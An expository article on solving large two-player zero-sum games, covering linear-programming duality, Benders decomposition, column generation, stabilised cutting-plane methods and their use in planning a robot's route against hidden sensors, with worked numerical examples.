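# The double oracle algorithm and Benders decomposition for large two-player zero-sum games

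## Zero-sum games as linear programs, and why large ones cannot be written down

The double oracle algorithm finds optimal play in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, when the players have too many possible strategies to list. It solves a small version of the game with a few strategies per player, searches the full game for a better strategy for each player, adds any it finds, and solves again. McMahan, Gordon and Blum derived it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) from Benders decomposition, a 1962 technique for solving large linear programs by adding constraints as needed. Their problem was planning a robot's path across a room partly watched by an opponent's hidden sensors. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024), later variants that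 use neural networks to learn the new strategies have played the board game Barrage Stratego and the video game StarCraft.

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every finite two-player zero-sum game can be written as a linear program, and most of what the double oracle algorithm does is easier to follow in that form.

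### Strategies, mixtures and the value of a game

A matrix game has two players and a table of numbers M. The row player picks a row i, the column player picks a column j without seeing that choice, and the row player pays the entry M(i, j) to the column player. The row player wants to minimize the payment, and the column player wants to maximize it. The game is zero-sum because one player's loss is the other's gain. Many textbooks have the column player pay the row player instead, which only changes some signs.

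Each row and each column is a pure strategy, a complete, non-random plan of play. In a game with many moves, such a plan is large. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, explains that a strategy for White in chess is a set of instructions for every situation in which White could have to move, and that two sets that differ in a single situation are different strategies. Once both players have chosen their strategies, they have no decisions left to make during play. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, used such plans to turn any finite game, including games with dice and shuffled cards, into one simultaneous choice by all the players.

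A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. If the row player uses mixed strategy x and the column player uses mixed strategy y, the expected payment is the sum of xᵢ M(i, j) yⱼ over all rows i and columns j.

A best response is a pure strategy that does best against a given mixture of the opponent. Mixing cannot improve on it, because the payment under a mixture is a weighted average of the payments under its pure strategies. It follows, as von Stengel (2021) states in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, that a mixture does as well as possible against an opponent exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response. Checking a mixture therefore requires comparing only finitely many rows or columns, rather than infinitely many mixtures. An equilibrium is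 a pair of mixtures that both meet this condition, so that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every matrix game has one. In symbols,

min over x of (max over y of the expected payment) = max over y of (min over x of the expected payment).

On the left, the row player commits to a mixture first, and the column player replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. On the right, the column player commits first. Committing first is usually a disadvantage with pure strategies, but with mixtures the two sides are equal, and the number they share is the value of the game. The result was not obvious at the time. Forgó recounts that Émile Borel, who had worked on the question a few years earlier, failed to prove the equality and doubted that it held.

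### The linear program and its dual

The left side of the theorem translates directly into a linear program. Let z be a ceiling on what the column player can earn. The row player looks for the mixture with the lowest ceiling:

minimise z
subject to Σᵢ xᵢ M(i, j) ≤ z for every column j,
Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i.

The linear program has one variable for each row, plus z, and one constraint for each column. Constraints for pure columns are enough, because no mixture of columns gives the column player more than the best column in it.

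Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. To see what those variables mean in a game, attach a weight yⱼ ≥ 0 to each column constraint, let the weights sum to 1, and add the weighted constraints together. The result is that z is at least the expected payment when the row player uses x and the column player uses y. That payment, in turn, is at least what the row player's best response would pay against y. Each choice of weights therefore puts a floor under z, and the dual program is the search for the highest floor:

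maximise w
subject to Σⱼ M(i, j) yⱼ ≥ w for every row i,
Σⱼ yⱼ = 1, and yⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j.

The dual variables are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a mixed strategy for the column player, and w is the income that this strategy guarantees against any opponent. Both programs have feasible solutions (any mixture will do, with z high enough or w low enough), so by the duality theorem of linear programming, the minimum z equals the maximum w. This is the standard derivation of the minimax theorem, and *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets it out in full. In practice, a solver that computes one player's optimal mixture also produces the other's.

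Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, but Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues from the text of the proof that he did not yet think of it as a theorem about linear inequalities. The link to linear programming emerged on 3 October 1947, when George Dantzig, then working on planning methods for the US Air Force, described linear programming to him. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls that he explained his problem in under a minute and that von Neumann then lectured for an hour and a half on its theory, conjecturing that it was equivalent to the theory of games. Writing a game as a linear program is easy, but turning an arbitrary linear program into a game is harder. Dantzig's 1951 construction for doing so had a gap that was not repaired until 2013, as Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024)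 recount in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*.

Von Neumann considered large games almost immediately. The bibliography in Kuhn and Tucker (1958), *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*, lists a mimeographed paper from May 1948 on a numerical method for zero-sum games "with large numbers of strategies".

### Four targets and one guard

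An attacker, the column player, chooses one of four targets, worth 10, 8, 5 and 2. A defender, the row player, can guard one of them. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the defender loses its worth and the attacker gains it. If the target is guarded, neither player gains or loses anything. This is a zero-sum security game, as defined in *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), restricted to one guard and zero payoffs for an attack on a guarded target.

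| Defender guards | Attack on 10 | Attack on 8 | Attack on 5 | Attack on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

With pure strategies, the outcome depends on which player commits first. A defender who commits first can do no better than always guard the first target, which loses 8 to an attacker who knows it. If the attacker commits first to a single target, the defender guards it and the attacker gets nothing.

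Now let the defender mix. An attack on a target worth w earns w times the probability that the guard is elsewhere. To hold that income down to v, the defender must guard the target with probability at least 1 − v/w, or not at all if w is no more than v. The guarding probabilities have to sum to 1, so the lowest achievable v is the one at which the requirements just use up the single guard. Suppose that v lies between 2 and 5, so that only the first three targets need protection. Then

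(1 − v/10) + (1 − v/8) + (1 − v/5) = 1,

which gives v = 2/0.425 = 80/17, or about 4.71. The supposition holds. The defender guards the targets with probabilities (9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0), each of the first three attacks earns exactly 80/17, and an attack on the fourth earns 2.

To find the attacker's mixture, consider how much the defender saves by guarding each target, which is the target's worth times the probability that it is attacked. The defender will mix over three targets only if all three savings are equal, so their attack probabilities must be inversely proportional to their worths. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1/10 to 1/8 to 1/5, which gives the mixture (4/17, 5/17, 8/17, 0) and makes each saving 40/17. The defender's expected loss is 120/17 if the guard stands at the fourth target and 80/17 if it stands at any other. The attacker's mixture thus guarantees an expected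 loss of at least 80/17, and because the defender's mixture limits the loss to at most 80/17, this is the value of the game.

The attacker most often hits the target worth 5, even though it is the least valuable of the three in play, because the defender leaves it open 16 times in 17. The attacker's probabilities are also the dual variables of the defender's program, so they measure how much the game's value changes when each constraint shifts slightly. For example, if every entry in the third column rose by a small amount ε, the value would rise by 8ε/17.

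A small increase in the fourth column would change nothing, and neither player's support contains the fourth target. Deleting its row and column leaves a three-by-three game with the same value and equilibrium, and its worth could rise from 2 to just under 4.71 without changing either. Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, solve the general problem with any number of attacks and guards, and their formula determines which targets are attacked. With one attack and one guard, an attacker who mixes over the k most valuable targets in inverse proportion to their worth can secure k − 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those worths. For k from 1 to 4 this comes to 0, 4.44, 4.71 and 3.24, and the value of the game is the largest of these. Including the fourth target lowers the payoff because too much of the attack would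 go to a target worth only 2.

Nine of the sixteen entries were therefore enough. But it took the other seven, or some argument about them, to know that.

### When the matrix is too large to store

Linear-programming software can easily solve a game with sixteen entries, and it can handle far larger ones. But a strategy is usually a combination of simpler choices, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of choices. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with police checkpoints on a road network. If there are 20 junctions with a road between every two, the network has 190 roads, and five checkpoints can be placed on them in about 2 billion ways. Each placement is a row of the matrix.

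Each of the attacker's columns is a route that never visits a junction twice. Between a fixed start and a fixed end, a route may pass through any selection of the other 18 junctions in any order, so there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. There are 380 ways to choose a start and an end, which brings the total to about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. The full matrix would have more than 10²⁸ entries. This example is still small. The simplified map of southern Mumbai that Jain and colleagues use has more than 250 junctions and 600 streets, and ten checkpoints can be placed on 600 streets in about 1.5 × 10²¹ ways.

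Games with several moves grow faster still, because a strategy has to cover every contingency. In chess, White has 20 possible opening moves and Black has 20 replies to each. The game tree to that point has only 421 nodes, as Forgó counts, but a plan for Black's first reply must specify an answer to each of the 20 openings, so there are 20²⁰ such plans, about 10²⁶. Writing a game with hidden information as a matrix can enlarge it doubly exponentially, as Zhang and Sandholm note, because the number of situations can grow exponentially with the length of the game, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations.

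The linear program for such games is correct, but it has a variable for every row and a constraint for every column of the payoff matrix, which makes it too large for any computer to store.

Finding a single best strategy in an enormous set is often much easier. Dantzig's favourite example was assigning 70 people to 70 jobs. There are 70! possible assignments, more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is far too many to check one by one. But the same problem can be written as a linear program with 4,900 variables, one for each pairing of a person with a job, and the simplex method solves it without listing the assignments.

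Shortest paths work similarly. The shortest route to a junction is the shortest route to one of its neighbours plus one more road. A route planner can therefore work outwards from the start, keeping only the shortest distance found so far to each junction. In the 20-junction network, it examines each of the 190 roads at most once in each direction, whereas a full list would contain 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes.

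McMahan, Gordon and Blum's robot has this advantage. If the opponent uses one sensor placement with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, a spot that only the first placement covers has an expected cost of 0.3, and a spot that both cover has an expected cost of 1. Because costs add up along a path, and so do expected values, a single map of expected costs can represent the opponent's mixture. An ordinary path-planning routine such as A* search finds the robot's best response on that map. Best responses can also be hard to compute when costs do not add up in this way, as in the checkpoint game, where a single interception ends the attack.

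A routine of this kind, called a best-response oracle, takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response from the full strategy set. Two oracles, one per player, are enough to check a proposed solution (x, y). The row player's best response to y gives the column player a payoff no greater than the value of the game, and the column player's best response to x gives a payoff no less than the value. If the two payoffs are equal, x and y form an equilibrium. In the four-target game, a defender and an attacker who both choose uniformly at random fail this check, because the attacker's best response gives the attacker 7.5 and the defender's best response gives the attacker 3.75. The value of the game is between these two numbers.

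Finding a solution to check is harder. An oracle returns pure strategies, while an equilibrium usually needs mixtures, and players who take turns best-responding to each other can cycle without reaching one. If the defender guards the target worth 10, the attacker's best response is the target worth 8. The defender moves the guard there, the attacker switches to 10, the guard moves back, and the cycle repeats. Neither player ever tries the target worth 5, which draws nearly half of all attacks in equilibrium. Can we find an equilibrium from best responses alone, without writing down the matrix?

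## Benders decomposition: solving a linear program by adding constraints as they are needed

Linear programs with too many constraints to write down also arise in industrial planning. Jacques Benders, a Dutch mathematician who joined Shell's Amsterdam laboratory in 1955, developed a method for solving them. Aardal, Hurkens and Lenstra (2025), in *Jacques Benders and his decomposition algorithm*, recount that he and his office mate Guus Zoutendijk had to plan refinery production, learned about linear programming on a visit to Shell's Californian branch, and programmed the simplex method when they returned. Linear programming lets every quantity vary continuously, but Benders found that some industrial problems were more realistic with discrete variables, which can represent a choice between alternatives. This finding led to his method, according to the citation for his gold medal from EURO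 (2009), the association of European operational research societies.

*Partitioning procedures for solving mixed-variables programming problems* (Benders, 1962) covers any problem whose variables fall into two groups, x and y, such that fixing y leaves a linear program in x. The y variables may have to be whole numbers, or they may enter the costs and constraints nonlinearly. Benders called his method partitioning. The name "Benders decomposition" probably dates from a 1963 working paper by Michel Balinski and Philip Wolfe, but neither of them could later produce a copy.

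### Splitting the variables

In the simplest case everything is linear, and the problem is to

minimise f·y + c·x
subject to By + Dx ≥ d, x ≥ 0, and y in Y,

where Y is the set of permitted values of y. Here x and y are ordinary decision variables, not mixed strategies. Now fix y. What remains is the subproblem, a linear program in x alone, and its optimal cost depends on y:

φ(y) = minimum of c·x subject to Dx ≥ d − By and x ≥ 0.

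The original problem is then to minimise f·y + φ(y) over Y. φ usually has no practical formula, but solving the subproblem gives its value at any single y.

It also gives more than that, as the dual of the subproblem makes clear:

φ(y) = maximum of u·(d − By) subject to uD ≤ c and u ≥ 0.

In the dual, y appears only in the objective, so the same vectors u are feasible whatever y is. Suppose that û is optimal at a trial value ŷ. At any other y, û is still feasible, though it may no longer be the best choice. Therefore

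φ(y) ≥ û·(d − By) for every y, with equality at ŷ.

This inequality is an optimality cut. It comes from solving the subproblem at one point, but it limits the cost everywhere.

The master problem uses a single variable θ in place of the unknown φ(y) and contains only the cuts found so far:

minimise f·y + θ
subject to y in Y, and θ ≥ u·(d − By) for each u found so far.

Each iteration solves the master problem to get a trial y, solves the subproblem at that y, and adds the new cut. Because the master problem leaves out some constraints, its optimal value is a lower bound on the true minimum, and adding cuts never lowers it. The trial y and the subproblem's x together form a feasible plan, so the plan's objective value is an upper bound. This value can rise from one iteration to the next, so the method keeps the plan with the lowest value so far. When the two bounds are equal, that plan is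 optimal. Benders maximised, so in his paper the master problem gives the upper bound.

### A capacity problem worked through

A firm can buy between 0 and 10 units of capacity at 1 per unit. Demand will turn out to be 4 or 8, with equal probability, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. How much capacity should the firm buy?

The capacity is y, and the subproblem computes the expected cost of shortages. Its dual has one price for each level of demand. Each price lies between 0 and 1.5, where 1.5 is the shortage cost of 3 multiplied by the probability of one half. A price is 1.5 if there is a shortage at that level of demand and 0 if there is capacity to spare. Shortage costs cannot be negative, so the master problem can start with θ ≥ 0.

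With no other cuts, the cheapest choice is to buy nothing. The expected shortage cost is then 1.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 8 = 18. Both prices are 1.5, so the cut is θ ≥ 1.5(4 − y) + 1.5(8 − y), or θ ≥ 18 − 3y. The master problem now minimises y + θ subject to this cut and θ ≥ 0. The solution is y = 6 with θ = 0, which gives a lower bound of 6. The plan actually costs 9, because 6 units of capacity leave a shortage of 2 when demand is 8, which adds an expected cost of 3.

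At y = 6, only the higher demand causes a shortage, so the new cut is θ ≥ 1.5(8 − y). The solution moves to y = 8, where there are no shortages and the lower and upper bounds are both 8.

| Iteration | Capacity y | Expected shortage cost | Upper bound | Lower bound | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | θ ≥ 18 − 3y |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | θ ≥ 12 − 1.5y |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | none |

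Buying exactly 8 units of capacity is the right answer because each unit has a price of 1, and each of the first 4 saves an expected 3, each of the next 4 saves an expected 1.5, and any more would save nothing.

Suppose instead that capacity comes only in blocks of 5, so y must be 0, 5 or 10. The subproblem and the cut at y = 0 do not change. Solving the master problem now gives y = 5 and a lower bound of 8, and the plan costs 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. The cut at y = 5 is again θ ≥ 12 − 1.5y, which raises the lower bound to 9.5, so the method stops. The discrete choice affects only the master problem, which made the method useful for mixed-variable problems.

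### Infeasible trials and why the method ends

Every y in the capacity problem has a finite shortage cost, but in other problems a trial y may leave the subproblem with no feasible solution. Suppose the firm covers shortages by buying emergency supplies at 3 per unit, but only 3 units are available. With no capacity, it cannot meet a demand of 8.

When the subproblem is infeasible, its dual is unbounded if the dual has a feasible solution. The dual vector u can then move forever along some direction r while the dual objective keeps growing. The objective grows at the rate r·(d − By), so the master problem can exclude the trial with the feasibility cut r·(d − By) ≤ 0. In the example, moving along r raises the dual variables for the demand of 8 and the supply limit together, and the growth rate is (8 − y) − 3. The cut is therefore y ≥ 5, which is exactly the capacity needed.

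Many practical models avoid feasibility cuts by allowing shortages at a very high cost. *Double interior-point regularization for large-scale capacity expansion* (Göke and Sansavini, 2026) describes this for power system planning models, where a "loss-of-load" variable covers any electricity demand that the generators cannot meet.

Benders's proof that the method ends uses the fact that the dual's feasible set is a polyhedron with finitely many vertices and finitely many extreme rays, the edges that run off to infinity. If the dual has an optimal solution, the simplex method returns one at a vertex, and if the dual is unbounded, it returns an extreme ray. If the vertex returned at a trial ŷ already has a cut in the master problem, then θ is at least φ(ŷ), so the lower bound has reached the cost of the current plan and the method stops. A ray cannot repeat either, because its cut would have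 ruled out ŷ. Every iteration except the last therefore adds a new vertex or ray, so the method ends after finitely many iterations. The proof does not depend on the shape of Y, so it also holds when y must be a whole number, as long as the master problem is solved exactly.

The limit this puts on the number of iterations can be enormous. The capacity problem has two dual prices, each with two extreme values, so its dual has four vertices. With 30 possible levels of demand, it would have 2³⁰ vertices, more than a billion. Most of them would never matter here, because the shortage cost is a function of one variable with at most 31 straight pieces. But problems with many y variables have no such simple limit.

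Benders wrote that useful theoretical estimates of the number of steps did not yet exist, and he reported experiments instead. A typical test problem had 29 continuous variables, 27 zero-one variables and 34 constraints. The method solved it in eleven steps, although there are about 134 million ways to set the zero-one variables. The bounds were 152.58 and 233.37 after the first step, and 176.19 and 190.45 after the third, which closed more than four fifths of the gap. The remaining eight steps brought both bounds to 179.75. Rahmaniani, Crainic and colleagues list this slow finish among the method's main drawbacks in their 2016 literature review, *The Benders Decomposition Algorithm*. They also note that the master problem often takes more than 90% of the running time, since it is typically an integer program that grows with every cut.

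### Column generation: the same steps in the dual

Two years before Benders's paper appeared, Dantzig and Wolfe published a decomposition method for linear programs with too many variables. When the problem is entirely linear, Benders decomposition is the same as applying their method to the dual.

To see this in the capacity problem, take the dual of the master problem after the second cut. Give weight λ₁ to the cut θ ≥ 18 − 3y, weight λ₂ to θ ≥ 12 − 1.5y, and weight λ₀ to θ ≥ 0. The limit of 10 on capacity plays no part in the solution and can be left out. The dual is then to

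maximise 18λ₁ + 12λ₂
subject to 3λ₁ + 1.5λ₂ ≤ 1, λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, and all weights ≥ 0.

Each cut is now a variable, with its own column in the table of coefficients. Before the second cut added λ₂, the best choice was λ₁ = 1/3, with value 6. With λ₂, the best choice is λ₂ = 2/3 and λ₀ = 1/3, with value 8. These values are the two lower bounds found earlier. The capacity y is now the dual value of the constraint 3λ₁ + 1.5λ₂ ≤ 1, and it rises from 6 to 8.

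This process, called column generation, solves the program with a few columns, uses the resulting prices to search for the most profitable missing column, adds it, and solves again. At a price of 6, the λ₂ column earns 12 and uses resources worth 1.5 × 6 = 9, for a profit of 3. The search for that column is the subproblem at y = 6, where the expected shortage cost was also 3. When no missing column is profitable, the current solution is optimal for the full program.

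Paul Gilmore and Ralph Gomory applied column generation to the cutting-stock problem in 1961. In this problem, a paper mill must cut wide rolls into the narrower widths that customers order, using as few rolls as possible. Each way of cutting a roll, called a pattern, is a column of the linear program. With many widths, there are far too many patterns to list.

For example, say the rolls are 10 feet wide and customers want 30 pieces of 3 feet and 20 pieces of 4 feet. The search starts with two patterns, three 3-foot pieces per roll and two 4-foot pieces per roll, so the order takes 10 + 10 = 20 rolls. At this solution, a 3-foot piece is worth a third of a roll and a 4-foot piece is worth half. Finding a better pattern is a knapsack problem, in which 10 feet must be filled with pieces of the greatest total worth. The best pattern is two 3-foot pieces and one 4-foot piece, worth 2/3 + 1/2 =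 7/6 of a roll. It uses only one roll, so adding it improves the solution. The optimum of the linear program falls to 17.5 rolls, and no other pattern lowers it further. The minimum in whole rolls is therefore 18, with 15 cut to the new pattern and three cut into 4-foot pieces.

Benders pointed out that his procedures become versions of Dantzig and Wolfe's when the problem is linear. Zverovich, Fábián and colleagues (2012), in *A computational study of a solver system for processing two-stage stochastic LPs*, likewise describe Benders decomposition of a problem and Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition of its dual as identical in principle. Rahmaniani and colleagues explain that, with integer variables, Benders decomposition converges to the best integer solution, while Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition solves only a relaxation and needs a further search to find an integer solution.

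### Cuts as tangents to a convex function

Where the subproblem has a solution, φ(y) is the largest of finitely many linear functions of y, one for each vertex of the dual, so φ is convex and piecewise linear. In the capacity problem, the shortage cost falls with slope −3 until y = 4, then with slope −1.5 until y = 8, and is flat after that. Each optimality cut is a line that touches the graph of φ at the trial point and never rises above the graph. The master problem replaces the graph with the highest of the lines found so far and minimises that.

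This procedure is Kelley's cutting-plane method, which J. E. Kelley published in 1960. Cheney and Goldstein discovered it independently, according to *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method* (2014). The method can minimise any convex function over a bounded region, given a routine that returns the function's value and a slope at any chosen point. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006), which uses Benders decomposition to solve games, describes the decomposition as Kelley's method specialised to linear programs.

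The picture leads to a different bound on the number of iterations, one that does not count vertices. Lan (2019), in *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming*, gives a short proof. Suppose that the function never changes by more than M per unit of distance. The same is then true of the model made from the cuts, which agrees with the function at every point already tried. If the model's next minimum were within ε/M of one of those points, the model could drop by at most ε between the two, and the gap between the bounds would be at most ε. Until the gap is that small, each new trial point must therefore be at least ε/M away from all the earlier ones. Only a limited number of such points fit in a bounded region. For a box of side l in n dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the limit is

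(lM/ε + 1)ⁿ.

If lM/ε is 100, this comes to 101 iterations with one variable, about 10,000 with two and about 10²⁰ with ten. Lan, citing work by Yurii Nesterov, adds that it does not seem possible to improve the exponential dependence on n in general. Kelley's method can be that slow on badly chosen functions, but it is usually much faster in practice.

### Why the master's solution jumps, and how to damp it

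The capacity problem went smoothly partly because the master problem started with θ ≥ 0. Suppose it starts instead at y = 0 with only the cut θ ≥ 18 − 3y. Each extra unit of capacity then seems to save 3 without limit, so the solution jumps to the maximum, y = 10, with a lower bound of −2. The subproblem there returns the cut θ ≥ 0, and the solution jumps back to 6 before reaching 8.

With many variables, the jumps can continue for a long time. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. Early on, that corner is often far from every point tried so far, and the cuts there are much too optimistic. Zverovich and colleagues describe successive iterations in which the objective hardly changes while the y variables swing widely. Göke and Sansavini find that convergence in power-system planning slows sharply as more variables link the master problem to the subproblems.

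Stabilised versions keep the next trial point from moving too far. A trust-region method solves the master problem only within a set distance of the best point found so far. Proximal and bundle methods instead add a penalty that grows with distance from a reference point. The level method, which Claude Lemaréchal and colleagues published in 1995, sets a target cost between the current lower and upper bounds and moves to the nearest point at which the model meets the target. All these methods still use the ordinary cuts.

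Damping only slows convergence in the capacity problem, because a single variable leaves little oscillation to prevent. With the target halfway between the bounds and θ ≥ 0 imposed from the start, the level method tries 0, 3, 4.5 and 6.25, then approaches 8, halving the gap each time. The undamped method reaches 8 on its third try.

The theoretical guarantee is much better in high dimensions. Lemaréchal's group proved that the level method needs at most κ(DL/ε)² iterations to bring the gap below ε, as quoted by Zverovich and colleagues, where D is the diameter of the feasible region, L is the steepest slope of the function, and κ depends only on how the target is set. The number of variables no longer appears as an exponent, though D tends to grow with it. For bundle methods, *Rate of Convergence of the Bundle Method* (2016) proves a bound proportional to ln(1/ε)/ε when the function is strongly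 convex around its minimum, meaning it rises at least as fast as a quadratic in every direction.

These bounds are still too large to predict running times. Zverovich and colleagues report that the level method does much better in practice, and they cite Arkadi Nemirovski's observation that the solution to a problem with n variables gains about one accurate digit every n steps. They also compared several methods on planning problems with the same two-stage structure as the capacity example. In the largest instance of one family, with 52 first-stage variables and 32,768 possible futures, the full linear program has about 6 million variables. The results were as follows.

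| Method | Iterations of the master problem | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Benders decomposition | 122 | 195 |
| Level method | 62 | 128 |
| Trust region, separate cuts for each future | 3 | 300 |
| Regularised decomposition, separate cuts for each future | 4 | 223 |

On the full program, an interior-point solver took 258 seconds, and the simplex method did not finish within half an hour. The level method halved the number of iterations and cut the time by a third. The last two methods needed very few iterations but were slower, because separate cuts for each future make the master problem much larger. Regularised decomposition is a bundle method. Damping did not help on some easy problems. On a small airline problem, for example, plain Benders decomposition took 10 iterations and the level method took 17.

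Results in energy planning also vary. *Regularized Benders Decomposition for High Performance Capacity Expansion Models* (2024) reports that the level method avoids the oscillations of the basic version by choosing trial plans in the interior of the feasible region. According to Göke and Sansavini, damping has sped up convergence up to a hundredfold on one linear problem, but the gains differ greatly between cases. Their method, which stays near a reference plan and also moves through the interior, was 30 to 50% faster than other stabilised versions on their largest problems.

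Each of these methods needs a setting for how far the next trial may move, and Göke and Sansavini find no general rule in the literature for choosing it. Measuring straight-line distance also turns a linear master problem into a quadratic one. The quadratic problem is only modestly harder to solve when y is continuous, but Rahmaniani and colleagues report that, because of the extra difficulty, stabilisation has usually not been used on problems with discrete choices, the kind for which Benders designed his method.

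## One oracle: Benders decomposition applied to planning against an adversary

McMahan and colleagues needed routes for a robot that plays laser tag. The robot has a map of the room and must reach one of several goals, but an opponent has placed sensors that the robot cannot detect. The planner knows what the sensors would observe in each possible placement, but not which placement the opponent chose.

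If the planner knew the sensor placement, this would be an ordinary route-finding problem. The robot has to randomise because an opponent who can predict its route will watch it. One test map shows a hall at Carnegie Mellon University with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles. The opponent has one sensor, which can stand in any of four places and face any of eight directions, so there are 32 placements. In the solution, the robot picks at random among several routes to three goals. The opponent mostly uses four placements, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

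*Evasive Path Planning Under Surveillance Uncertainty* (Gilles and Vladimirsky, 2018) solves a continuous version of the problem. In one example with two possible observer positions, the best single path has an exposure of about 4.94 whichever position the observer takes. Choosing randomly between two other paths lowers the expected exposure to about 4.83. But one of those paths has an exposure of about 6.03 if the observer is in the worse position for it, so a planner who cannot risk a single bad run may prefer the single path. The method below minimises expected cost.

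### Counting visits

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step planning. It has a set of states, here the cells of the map, and a set of actions, here moves in 16 compass directions. Each action has a known probability of leading to each possible next state, and its cost depends only on the current state and the action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state.

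The cost vector c lists the cost of every state-action pair. In the laser tag experiments, each move has a cost based on its length. A cell in view of a sensor has an extra cost, which falls from 20 next to the sensor to 10 at the edge of its range. Each sensor placement therefore produces its own cost vector, and the vectors c₁, …, cₖ form the columns of a matrix C.

A policy's visit frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s before it reaches the goal. On a fixed route where every move succeeds, each frequency is 0 or 1. If a move on the route succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the move's frequency is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The policy's expected cost is the sum of f(s, a)c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, or f·c.

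Now let the opponent choose placement j with probability qⱼ. The robot cannot tell which placement is active, so its frequencies are the same for all of them, and its expected cost is

q₁(f·c₁) + … + qₖ(f·cₖ) = f·Cq.

This is linear in each of f and q when the other is fixed. The robot plans its best response using the vector Cq as its map of expected costs.

Frequencies also represent mixed strategies compactly. If the robot draws policy i with probability pᵢ, its overall frequencies are the average of the policies' frequencies, weighted by pᵢ. Conversely, dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a there, which turns any valid f into a stochastic policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses the same conversion for a learner whose costs change from one episode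 to the next, and calls the frequencies an occupancy measure, now the usual name.

Suppose a robot passes A or B, then a doorway, then C or D. One robot tosses a single coin to choose between A then C and B then D. Another tosses a new coin at each fork, so it can take any of the four routes. Both visit each of the four places with frequency 1/2, so a sensor that covers A and C detects each robot once on average. But it detects the first robot at least once with probability 1/2, and the second with probability 3/4. The two robots are equivalent only if costs add up, and would not be if one detection ended the game.

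### The six linear programs

McMahan and colleagues build up to their algorithm through six programs. Two of them solve the ordinary planning problem, where the cost vector c is known:

(1) maximise v(start)
subject to Ev + c ≥ 0.

(2) minimise f·c
subject to Eᵀf + e = 0 and f ≥ 0.

The matrix E holds the transition probabilities, with 1 subtracted wherever the next state is the current one, and e is a vector with a 1 for the start state and 0 elsewhere. In program (1), v(s) is the cost of getting from s to the goal. Each constraint says that v(s) is at most the cost of one action plus the expected cost from wherever it leads. The largest v(start) that satisfies the constraints is the cost of the best policy. Program (2) is the dual, and its variables are the visit frequencies. Its equations require the robot to leave each state as often as it enters, counting the start as one entry.

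The next two programs solve the whole game:

(3) minimise z
subject to Eᵀf + e = 0, f·cⱼ ≤ z for every placement j, and f ≥ 0.

(4) maximise v(start)
subject to Ev + Cq ≥ 0, Σⱼ qⱼ = 1, and q ≥ 0.

Program (3) chooses the robot's frequencies to minimize z, the highest expected cost that any placement can cause. Program (4), its dual, finds the opponent's best mixture. In the paper, the placement constraints in (3) appear with the wrong sign, as z + f·cⱼ ≤ 0. With that sign, z could fall without limit, so the program would have no optimal solution. The version above corrects the sign, which makes (4) its dual, as intended. McMahan's 2006 thesis has the same error in its version of (3), but has the correct sign in a program for a more general class of games.

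The game has a row for every deterministic policy, but programs (3) and (4) grow only with the size of the map and the number of placements. They can still be large. The finest grid in the experiments has 269 by 226 cells with 16 moves per cell, so (3) has almost a million frequency variables.

The last two programs split off the planning:

(5) maximise θ(q)
subject to Σⱼ qⱼ = 1 and q ≥ 0.

(6) maximise θ
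subject to θ ≤ fᵢ·Cq for every policy i found so far, Σⱼ qⱼ = 1, and q ≥ 0.

Here θ(q) is the optimal value of program (1) with c = Cq, which is the robot's lowest expected cost against the mixture q. Program (5) is a rewritten form of (4). It is not linear, because the slope of θ(q) changes wherever the robot's best policy changes. Program (6) is a linear approximation that the algorithm can solve. The printed version leaves out the requirement that q be a probability distribution. Without that requirement, scaling up q would raise θ indefinitely.

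### Turning policies into cuts

In program (4), fixing q leaves a linear program in v, which is the structure that Benders decomposition needs. The subproblem is program (1), and its dual variables are visit frequencies. The valid frequencies depend on the map but not on q, so the policy f found at a trial q gives a bound that holds for all mixtures:

θ(q′) ≤ f·Cq′ for every mixture q′, with equality at q.

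The policy adds this cut to the master problem (6). Feasibility cuts are unnecessary because the robot can always reach the goal and no cost is negative.

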